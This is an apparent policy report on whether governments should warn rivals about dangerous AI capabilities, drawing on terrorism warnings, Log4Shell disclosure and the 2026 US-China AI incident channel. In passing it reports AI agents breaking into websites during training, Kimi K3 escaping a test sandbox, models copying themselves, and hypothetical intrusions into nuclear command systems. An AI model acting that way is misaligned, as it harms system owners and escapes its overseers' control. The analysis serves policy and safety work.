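A senior officer checks whether the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different officer should decide whether to waive the duty to warn. An agency can stay silent if the victim already knows, is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or can't reasonably be reached. It can also stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources, staff or operations, or those of a foreign partner that supplied the information. If no exception applies, the agency should warn when in doubt.

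The agency then prepares a "tear line", a version of the message that leaves out how it learned of the threat. It can deliver the warning anonymously if that is the only way to protect a source. It must keep a record of warnings and waivers, but nobody can enforce the duty in court, and the public cannot know how often agencies have let an attack go ahead.

### Kerman, January 2024

On 3 January 2024 two Islamic State suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, at a memorial for Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general killed by an American drone exactly four years earlier. Three weeks later, an American official said that the United States had privately warned Iran before the attack under the duty to warn, as The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack ahead of deadly Kerman* reported.

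Officials quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack* said the U.S. warning was "specific enough about the location and sufficiently timely" to have helped Iran stop the bombing or reduce the deaths. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, learned that the warning came more than a week before the attack, but The Washington Post dates it to January, which would have given Iran two days at most.

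Iran's state news agency quoted an unnamed diplomatic source who denied that there had been any warning. An unnamed security source added that, even if there had been one, Washington would only have been protecting itself from Iran's response. Jhaveri, Ganzeveld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* that the denial fits Iranian officials' efforts to blame the bombing on the United States and Israel. Tehran could hardly blame Washington for the attack and also admit that Washington had tried to prevent it. But the evidence for the warning is also thin, because it comes from anonymous American officials and the message itself isn't public.

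### Crocus City Hall, March 2024

The warning to Russia is better documented. On 6 March 2024 the CIA's Moscow station told Russian officials about a plot by ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials told The Washington Post that the warning named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, as a potential target. On 7 March the US embassy publicly warned that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts" and advised Americans to avoid them for 48 hours.

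Gunmen did attack the hall, but later than the warning had predicted. They struck on 22 March, 15 days after the public alert, and killed more than 140 people. Three days before the attack, President Vladimir Putin had told leaders of the FSB, Russia's security service, that the Western warnings were "outright blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society".

Russia seems to have acted on the information at first. One American official said the warning also mentioned plans to attack a synagogue, and a day after the warning the FSB said it had foiled an Islamic State plot to attack a synagogue in Moscow. A 15-year-old who worked in the concert hall's cloakroom said that staff had been told what to do in an attack and that security checks had become stricter, with trained dogs. Some American officials suspect that the Russians relaxed when nothing happened in the following days.

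Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, later called the information "too general" to identify the attackers. The Post says the naming of the venue directly contradicts this, but both accounts could be true, because police could know which building to guard without knowing who the gunmen were. On the night of the attack, the gunmen met no significant resistance, and Russian media reported that specialised police took over an hour to arrive.

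### Why Moscow distrusted a true warning

The warning was easier for Russia to dismiss because it came from a country that was supporting Ukraine, and because it was about the Islamic State when Putin was focused on Ukraine. In the same speech, he told the FSB that its most important job was in Ukraine and compared Ukrainian forces to terrorists. The warning was also partly public, which made it easier to treat as an attempt to frighten Russians.

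Habitual suspicion probably mattered as well. Steven Hall, a retired American intelligence official whom Newsday cites, wrote that Russian officials can see American offers of cooperation as naive and look for ways to exploit them. Officials who think like that will naturally wonder what the other side hopes to gain. Washington's warning was correct, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that the Kremlin took it as "proof" of American involvement.

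Yet Putin had accepted such warnings before. In December 2017 he phoned President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip about a planned attack in St Petersburg, reportedly on the Kazan Cathedral (Bach, 2017, *Putin Thanked Trump for a CIA Tip that Helped Thwart a Terrorist*). He thanked the Americans again in 2019. Relations were better then, but the 2017 tip was also easier to believe because it led Russian police to the people planning the attack, while a warning that gives only a place can look false until the attack happens.

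Warnings can fail because of poor follow-up as well as distrust. In 2011 Russia told the United States that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived there, was a follower of extremist groups. American officials investigated him and decided he wasn't a threat. Two years later, he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A US government review found that officials hadn't followed up on the warning adequately.

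Direct contact may help warnings work. The Islamist group HTS took power in Syria in December 2024, and about two weeks later American intelligence officials began meeting its representatives in person to exchange information. Officials quoted by the Daily Herald credit American warnings with stopping an Islamic State bombing of a Shiite shrine near Damascus in January 2025.

### From a bomb plot to a model

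The tear line would work well for AI. CAISI could keep its test questions private and still tell another government that a model builds working exploits. The recipient could also check the warning by downloading the model and testing it, whereas Russia couldn't check the CIA's claim about Crocus City Hall without knowing its source.

The directive wouldn't require CAISI to say anything, though. The Kimi K3 assessment described an ability to attack poorly defended networks, with no attacker, victim or date, so it falls far short of specific information about an impending killing. The victims could be in any country, and Beijing is responsible for protecting only some of them. Police can end a bomb plot by arresting the plotters, but arresting one person who misuses a downloaded model leaves every other copy in circulation.

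### Coordinated disclosure and Log4Shell

People who find flaws in software usually practise coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, and the maker prepares a fix, called a patch. Both try to keep the details secret until the patch is ready, then publish them so that users know to install it. The maker hears first because it can repair the flaw and because early publicity would help attackers.

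In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, followed this custom when he reported a flaw in Log4j, a free program that keeps records of activity on computer systems. Developers had built it into thousands of other products. A feature added in 2013 let attackers make a system fetch and run their code by getting a specially written message into those records. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and American analysts gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

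The dates below come from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government. The one exception is the date of the first report to the Chinese ministry, which comes from ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

- 24 November: Chen emails the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, with a working demonstration of the flaw.
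- 29 November: Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a fix on a public website.
- 6 December: Apache marks a test version of the repaired software.
- 9 December: BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts about the flaw on WeChat, and Alibaba's engineer alerts Apache. A third party tells China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.
- 10 December: Apache releases the patch, earlier than planned.
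- 13 December: Alibaba tells the ministry, according to the Chinese government.

Apache had decided that secrecy was impractical for such widely used software, so it made the repair in public. The board thought BoundaryX might have worked out the flaw from the test version but couldn't confirm it. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

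### Why the ministry penalised Alibaba

Later that December, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its system for sharing information about cyber threats. Chinese media said this was because Alibaba hadn't reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. The ministry published no explanation and didn't answer when the American board asked about a penalty.

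China's rules on software flaws had taken effect less than three months before Chen's email. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry had issued the rules jointly in July (Duan and Xie, 2021). Companies must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, a requirement that Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, they must also tell that supplier immediately, according to the law firm Garrigues.

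Alibaba's report to Apache was therefore in line with the rules, but it is less clear whether Alibaba also had to tell the ministry. The South China Morning Post says the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's software, which would cover Log4j. But if Log4j was part of a product that Alibaba sold, the two-day deadline may have applied. Either way, the suspension gave other Chinese companies good reason to treat reporting to the ministry as mandatory.

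Foreign critics worry about what the state could do with these reports. If Alibaba had told the ministry about Log4Shell within two days of emailing Apache, officials would have known by 26 November, two weeks before the patch. They could have used the time to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones. The board raised the possibility of such break-ins, and also feared that the penalty would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to software makers.

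Log4Shell doesn't show that this happened. The board examined classified evidence and found no sign that Chinese, Iranian, North Korean or Russian hackers had used the flaw before 9 December. One company saw some activity from 1 December, but thought it looked like somebody testing Chen's demonstration. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, but China's rules are more worrying because they oblige private companies to supply such flaws.

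### No patch for downloaded weights

An evaluator can follow the first half of coordinated disclosure by telling the developer what it found before the weights are public. The eleven days between K3's online launch and the release of its weights were a natural time to do this, like the days before a software company issues a patch.

The second half depends on a patch, and a developer cannot patch weights that somebody has already downloaded. Software patches also spread slowly, and the board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to survive for a decade or longer. But the owner of a vulnerable server wants the repair because he is the potential victim, while someone using K3 to attack networks has no reason to replace it with a safer version. A warning can still help the people whose software the model might be used to attack, because they can patch that software.

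China's rules also complicate a private report to a Chinese developer. A model's ability to write exploits probably isn't a "flaw" that the developer must report, since nothing in the product is broken. But if the evaluator's evidence included an unpatched flaw the model had found in someone else's software, the developer might feel bound to pass it to the ministry, as Alibaba's experience suggests. The evaluator would be safer sending only the conclusion, or using flaws that already have patches, as ExploitBench does.

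### Disease: Article 9(2)

Under Article 9(2) of the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must "as far as practicable" inform the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a public health risk outside its territory that could spread disease internationally. The evidence must be exported or imported human cases, contaminated goods, or animals or insects that carry the infection. The article doesn't require laboratory proof, but on a plain reading, an intelligence report of an outbreak that hasn't yet crossed a border wouldn't be enough.

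Britain was in this position in September 2012, when it had a patient and laboratory evidence in London but the source of the danger was in the Middle East. Doctors were treating a Qatari man who had recently travelled to Saudi Arabia. British tests found a new coronavirus, later named MERS, and Britain told WHO on 22 September.

Under the Regulations, WHO assesses reports from outside sources and passes the information to the country where the event is supposedly happening. It must try to verify the report with that country before acting on it, and the country must at least give a first reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours. WHO may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". American intelligence agencies protect the source by default, since a tear line should never reveal it.

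Outsiders can rarely judge how well governments keep the duty in Article 9(2), because they seldom learn what evidence a government had or when it received it. The Regulations contain no penalties. Governments have failed to meet the related duty to answer WHO in at least one important case. According to WHO's timeline, it asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January. Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks at home. South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from the region. Reporting another country's outbreak avoids that risk, but it may anger that country's government.

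A go-between like WHO would be useful for AI, because the country that found the danger wouldn't have to persuade its rival directly. No international body has similar authority to ask a government about a dangerous AI model, and the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 connects only the two of them. A go-between also needs both rivals to take part, and in January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving WHO.

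Article 9(2) requires evidence that a danger has already crossed a border, which would work badly for AI. Doctors may still have time to isolate patients and trace their contacts after the first exported case of a disease. But an open-weight model crosses a border when someone abroad first downloads it, and by then the developer has already lost control of the copies.

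## The US–China channel for AI incidents

At their Washington summit of 23–25 September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel between their governments for AI incidents. The channel seems the obvious way for the United States to warn China about a Chinese model, or the reverse, but whether it would cover such warnings depends largely on what counts as an "incident". Neither government had publicly defined the term when the two presidents met again in November.

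### The September announcements

In May, after Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of a "protocol" to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

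The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the main passage, which announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the two countries about the technology's risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and also set up a channel for "SI incidents".

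China's foreign ministry announced almost the same things in different words. It described a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the ministry continued to use "AI".

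The American term "super intelligence" probably doesn't narrow the channel, because Trump and CAISI's renamed successor both use it as another name for AI. Read literally, though, it would exclude every Chinese model in these cases, since even Kimi K3 was well behind the best American ones. An official who wanted to ignore a warning about a mid-ranking model could therefore argue that the channel doesn't cover it.

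Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. An exchange of warnings wouldn't require either country to accept rules from the other, so his objection doesn't obviously rule it out.

### The break-ins in the background

Neither government's wording mentions a particular incident, but American AI agents had been breaking into other people's systems for months. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said that in June, during internal training and evaluation, one model entered non-public parts of a service that publishes Australian health insurance statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model reached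 individual patients' records.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November, researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if something similar involved sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", The Straits Times reported. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a worse scenario in which agents get into systems connected to nuclear command and the intrusion leads to nuclear escalation.

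In both scenarios, one government knows that its own country's AI has caused an accident and has to convince the other government of this quickly. A dangerous-capability finding is different because the government with the information has learned about the other country's AI, and no accident has happened.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that China's public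 summary of the September agreement did not list testing practices. The exchange may therefore have been an American hope rather than an agreed agenda item.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) had reported that they would work out the details of the channel there, and Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) said they were still expected to discuss it that day. If they settled anything, they didn't announce it. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, but it appeared before the United States had published its own account.

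Bessent made the one concrete addition when he told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency Xinhua used broader wording, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump used the wider summit to oppose global rules for AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

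In the same interview, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that an American technological lead was the best defence. AsiaOne's report names no model or attack, and doesn't mention whether he had raised this with the Chinese the day before. If he had evidence of attacks, sharing it would have been a natural first use of the channel. The presidents' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

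### Is a finding an incident?

A test result is a poor fit for the ordinary meaning of "incident" because it describes something that could happen, not something that has happened.

Karson and Koh define an incident more precisely, as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger human life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that develop slowly. Karson and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and don't speak for either government. They wrote their proposal after the May summit and weren't interpreting the September agreement.

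Bessent may have added another condition. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that either government could alert the other to a serious incident involving "its models". The natural reading is that each government would report on its own country's models, which would exclude nearly everything a foreign evaluator finds. But these are a journalist's words, and "its" could also refer to the government receiving the alert. The Straits Times' report of the same speech contains no such restriction, so the phrase is weak evidence that Bessent set one.

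### An agent that has broken into a foreign network

If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the incident would easily fit the public wording, because it would have happened in the other country and Washington would be reporting on an American model. The main doubt is whether it would be "serious" enough. The Australian break-in might not meet Karson and Koh's definition, because it hardly called for a large-scale response.

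Open weights make this harder. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads Kimi K3 and uses it to break into an American company. This is clearly an incident, but if each government reports only on its own country's models, the warning would have to come from the Chinese government, which may know nothing about it. Karson and Koh's proposal handles this case better because it covers misuse by non-state actors and has no rule about whose model is involved.

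It can also be hard to tell whose model was involved in an incident. In October, a team with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. According to Khaleej Times, Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. If one of those models was American, each government could reasonably expect the other to report the incident.

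### A model that completes a simulated attack

Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs. The test harmed no real company and required no emergency response. The result is not an "incident" in the ordinary sense or by Karson and Koh's definition, though it could matter more than a minor real break-in.

A laboratory test can still produce an incident if the model escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did when it entered the Australian service. The channel could then cover the escape, but not the model's test score. K3's reported bypass of a UK AISI sandbox in August is harder to classify, because the behaviour was unexpected but may not have endangered anyone. Britain isn't a party to the channel in any case.

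The new dialogue is a better place to raise a laboratory result. "Risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover what K3 can do, and the announcements don't limit either government to discussing its own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A short statement that a model completed a simulated attack could qualify, as long as the evaluator kept the test itself private.

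Bessent's exchange of testing practices need not include how particular models scored. It could cover only how each government builds a simulated network, how many attempts it allows and whether it switches off a model's filters. This would still be useful, because Beijing would find an American result easier to assess if it already understood the method.

### A model whose weights are not yet public

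A fast channel would help most if testers found a dangerous capability in a model a few days before its developer planned to release it as open weights. The public wording does not make clear whether the channel would cover this case, since there would have been no accident or attack, and publishing the weights would be a deliberate business decision.

Karson and Koh's examples of incidents include non-state actors stealing a leading model's weights, which then spread uncontrolled. Their definition doesn't seem to cover a developer publishing the same weights, even though this gives the same people access, because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has yet misused the model. It would become an incident only with the first serious attack, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

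Two earlier American ideas come closer. The first, a protocol that Bessent mentioned in May, was about keeping powerful models from non-state actors, who can get one most easily when its weights are published. The published descriptions of the September channel and dialogue don't mention a similar aim. The second, according to Stan, was a US proposal before the summit for alerts about AI incidents that amount to national security threats. An imminent release could be such a threat, but the alerts would cover it only if it also counted as an incident.

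The dialogue could in principle cover an unreleased model, but it would often be too slow. The joint assessment of K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, while the September agreement allowed about two months before the next exchange. Karson and Koh point out that even the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. That would have used up half of the four days.

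### Who would answer, and what they would have to do

Analysts' main complaint is that the governments haven't published the practical details. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche argued that they still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". EconoTimes found no answer to either question in the public statements available on 17 November, and nothing about what should happen after an alert. Without an agreed procedure, Beijing could respond to a US warning about a model's capabilities by testing the model, calling the developer, asking for evidence or doing nothing.

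Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American side of the channel, with CAISI's support. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before their release. The channel would then connect CAISI with people able to assess its results. But Karson and Koh would limit the channel to factual information about incidents and exclude intelligence exchange, so CAISI couldn't simply use it to send test results. They leave room for the two governments to widen its scope later.

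Al-Sayed's more basic objection is that a channel would be pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies, because the companies hold most of the information. Some of the recent hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them. People often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, as a model for such channels, but those centres carry messages about each government's own actions under arms control treaties. The objection is strong for break-ins but weaker for findings like those on GLM-5.2 and K3, because government institutes produced them and already have the results. For the same reason, Chan's observation that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" matters less for these findings.

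The channel also depends on someone answering. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. They recommend using the new channel regularly outside emergencies to keep it working, and having civilians host it, because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, a modest sign that talks can continue when relations are strained.

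## Should the finding be given to the other government?

The table compares the main cases, including Kimi K3's escape from a UK AISI sandbox, which the American security firm Frontier Security reported to Bloomberg in August 2026. K3 did not go on to attack other companies' websites, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The last column lists later events, which the findings did not necessarily cause.

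| Model | Tester and finding | Told first | Time taken | Reception | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco, Anthropic: weak refusals; METR: no new autonomous abilities | The public | Within six weeks of release | Complaints of double standards | DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks worked |
| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI: result unpublished | Commerce Department | Tested within a week | None | Months of indecision, by one official's account |
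| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI: easy to hijack and jailbreak | The public | Eight months after R1 | Boasts from Lutnick, charges of protectionism | Support for a ban on government devices |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI: eight months behind | The public | Tested in April, published 1 May | Dispute over benchmarks | No known policy change |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI: builds exploits when asked neutrally | The public | One month | No known Chinese reply | Z.ai delayed its next model's weights by two weeks |
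| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI: completed one simulated attack in ten | The public | One week, before the weights | Opposite readings in the press | Weights out on time; next model trained on filtered data |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security: escaped a sandbox | Bloomberg | Three weeks | No immediate comment from Moonshot or AISI | Nothing known |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | Fudan: can copy themselves | The public | Five months after Llama 3.1 | OpenAI's view unchanged | A larger study |
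| American and Chinese models | Shanghai AI Lab: risks mostly manageable | The public | Varied | No known government reply | Updated tests |
| Claude Code | China's industry ministry: a "security back-door" | Users | Unknown | No comment from Anthropic | Advice to uninstall or upgrade |

No tester or tester's government is publicly known to have taken any of these findings directly to the other government. Nearly all the testers simply published their results. Neither the Chinese nor the US government is known to have responded to a finding about what its own country's models can do.

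The cases differ mainly in how much a warning could have achieved. Most of the DeepSeek findings concerned weak refusals and risks to users, which would hardly justify contacting the Chinese government. GLM-5.2 and K3 gave attackers better models than they could download before, but only the joint K3 assessment was published while the developer still controlled the weights. The Claude Code warning also concerned a product its developer could still repair, although the ministry addressed the warning to users.

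### The case for telling the home government

The argument for notification needs four premises:

1. The home government can influence the developer.
2. It may not already know the result.
3. A warning is most useful before the weights are public.
4. The harm crosses borders.

China's government has influence over its AI companies. Models must pass official safety and content reviews before release, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*, although the rules don't cover what people do to a model afterwards. It is less clear whether the government would use this influence to hold back open weights. The day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that he also warned about AI's rapid advance.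 Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance, thought it plausible that China would reconsider open releases of its leading models but said "the bar for doing so is high". Observers have predicted a crackdown since R1, as Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out, but the open releases have continued. The national government could probably have delayed the release of K3's weights, but Beijing's city government was promoting the model.

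Officials in Beijing may well not know how good a Chinese model is at hacking. No public evidence shows that China's pre-release reviews test whether a model can build exploits, and Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described people in China's AI industry as occupied mainly with chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright. But once CAISI publishes a result, officials in Beijing can read it. Their possible ignorance is therefore a good reason to share unpublished results, such as the first R1 test, but a much weaker reason to share the later reports, which were published.

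The timing premise is the easiest to accept, because nobody can recall open weights. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made this point at the same Shanghai conference and suggested sharing only models below a risk threshold. But evaluators have rarely been fast enough. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 came too late, and no foreign test of K3.1 Pro is known to have appeared before its release. Unless evaluators speed up or developers wait longer, most warnings will concern models already released.

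Harm from hacking crosses borders. K3 works just as well against a poorly defended company in China as against one in America. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) adds that a serious incident would probably cause a public backlash in both countries and hurt the open-model industry, which gives Beijing a commercial reason to care. The claim that harm crosses borders applies less well to findings about political narratives or insecure code, because those mostly affect people who choose to use the model.

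K3 is the only case in the table that comes close to meeting all four conditions, and even there Beijing might have known the result and done nothing. A warning about GLM-5.2 could have helped Chinese companies prepare, but it would have come too late to affect the release.

### What a rival could learn from a warning

Telling Beijing that K3 can attack a network also informs China's security services, which might start using the model before anyone has prepared for it. This risk is fairly small with an open-weight model, because those services can download it and run their own tests. Even before the weights came out, they could presumably have used Moonshot's online service or asked the company. Sharing the finding would save them some time and suggest where to look.

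Sharing the test methods is more sensitive than sharing the conclusion. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than the sender, reveal national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge cooperation to be harder on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on agreed protocols or methods of verifying claims, though they don't advise against trying.

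Evaluations are hard to share partly because an elicitation technique that helps a model in a test can also help it in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and later became part of some models' standing instructions. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer who wants that skill a way to measure progress.

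The evaluator can leave most of this out of a warning. The warning has to include what the model did and how sure the evaluator is, but not the best prompts or the private tasks. Bucknall and colleagues also count standards for reporting AI incidents, including who should receive which information, among the protocols that rivals could more easily agree on. By that reasoning, the two governments could agree on a standard form for warnings without sharing the tests behind them.

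The United States gave this sort of limited help in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the same devices. It suggests that Washington might do better to avoid technical cooperation, which could improve Chinese AI, and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. A short factual warning seems closer to incident reporting than to technical cooperation.

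Keeping tests private makes a warning harder to believe. ExploitBench is public, so Chinese officials could have rerun that half of the K3 assessment. The more alarming result came from a test on AISI's simulated network, which they probably couldn't rerun without British help. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments that let one party test a model without exposing the test data. This might eventually solve the problem, but a government would still have to trust the environment.

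### A warning or a pretext for sanctions

The distillation accusations against Moonshot came on 22 July, one day before the K3 assessment, so a private warning that week could easily have looked like part of the same campaign.

The proposal in Just Security for testing, then standards, then restrictions would strengthen that suspicion. The former State Department official who wrote it wants to use test results as evidence for barring some Chinese models from American hosting services. Precedents include the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and its rule on Chinese connected cars. The article also calls for the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers through tighter export controls and sanctions. It doesn't propose warning Beijing about the findings.

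The article proposes regular joint tests with allies, which it says would make it much harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism. Joint testing should reduce doubts about the measurements, but it would do much less to reduce doubts about how Washington intends to use them, particularly when the article has already explained that intention. The article also suggests including Taiwan's evaluators, which Beijing would surely object to regardless of the quality of their work.

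Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts are sceptical for another reason. They see China as already having a fairly complete system of AI rules, while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, and ask why Washington keeps trying to lead the discussion of safety. Others say that if Americans are really worried, they should regulate their own companies first. The question about motives is fair, but K3 can do what it did in the test whether or not Congress has passed an AI law.

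Chinese scholars also differ on how much trade disputes should matter. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), wanted officials on both sides to communicate more so that the presidents' agreements take effect. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, stressed that Washington must deal with the friction caused by its new chip rules. Neither was discussing model tests, but Wu's approach could allow technical officials to exchange findings during a trade dispute, while He Weiwen's suggests the dispute would affect everything else.

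The best reply to the charge of pretext is to decide in advance what a bad result will lead to, and to apply the same rule to American models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* proposes a similar approach, in which both Chinese and American models would have to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the US market, and the government could withdraw them if later tests found a flaw. A Chinese company would then gain market access by passing. The article concedes that China might not want to submit models to an American agency. A developer that gives its weights away may also not care enough about the US market to take the tests.

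Threats of sanctions haven't made talks impossible. In July, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could prevent both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit. The summit went ahead and produced the incident channel.

### When the result is already public

Sending a finding privately to the other government can seem pointless once it has been published. This was nearly the case for GLM-5.2, because the weights had been out for a month and the report was free to read. An official copy might still have been polite, but it's hard to see what it would have changed.

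Before release, evaluators can use a direct message to ask the government to request a delay, offer a call with the testers and set a time for an answer, none of which they can do with a web page. They can also begin the message with the result that matters most for the release, which for K3 was the completed network attack.

Another reason to tell some people before everyone else is to give them time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that whoever finds a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, and give them as much time as possible before the news becomes public. In one of the paper's examples, testers find a hacking ability in an unreleased model, and the government and AI developers use that ability to protect critical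 infrastructure.

This could have worked for K3 even without China's help. CAISI would have been the finder, and the defenders would have been browser makers, network operators and security agencies. The proposal is about American agencies and companies and includes no procedure for warning a rival. But a coordinator would at least give one office the job of deciding whether to warn a rival, which no American agency clearly has now. The decision could be awkward, because giving defenders more time to prepare before Beijing is told would leave Beijing less time to influence the developer.

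### Racing and open weights

A warning might also encourage the recipient to catch up. The K3 assessment showed how far the model trailed American ones at building exploits, and an ambitious official could respond by funding more hacking research. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which developers treat a difficult test as a target. But one private message would add little to the existing pressure. Karson and Koh report that Anthropic's Mythos had already become a significant concern among Chinese AI risk specialists, and American companies advertise their scores anyway. The sender could leave out the American results, but this would make the warning look more one-sided.

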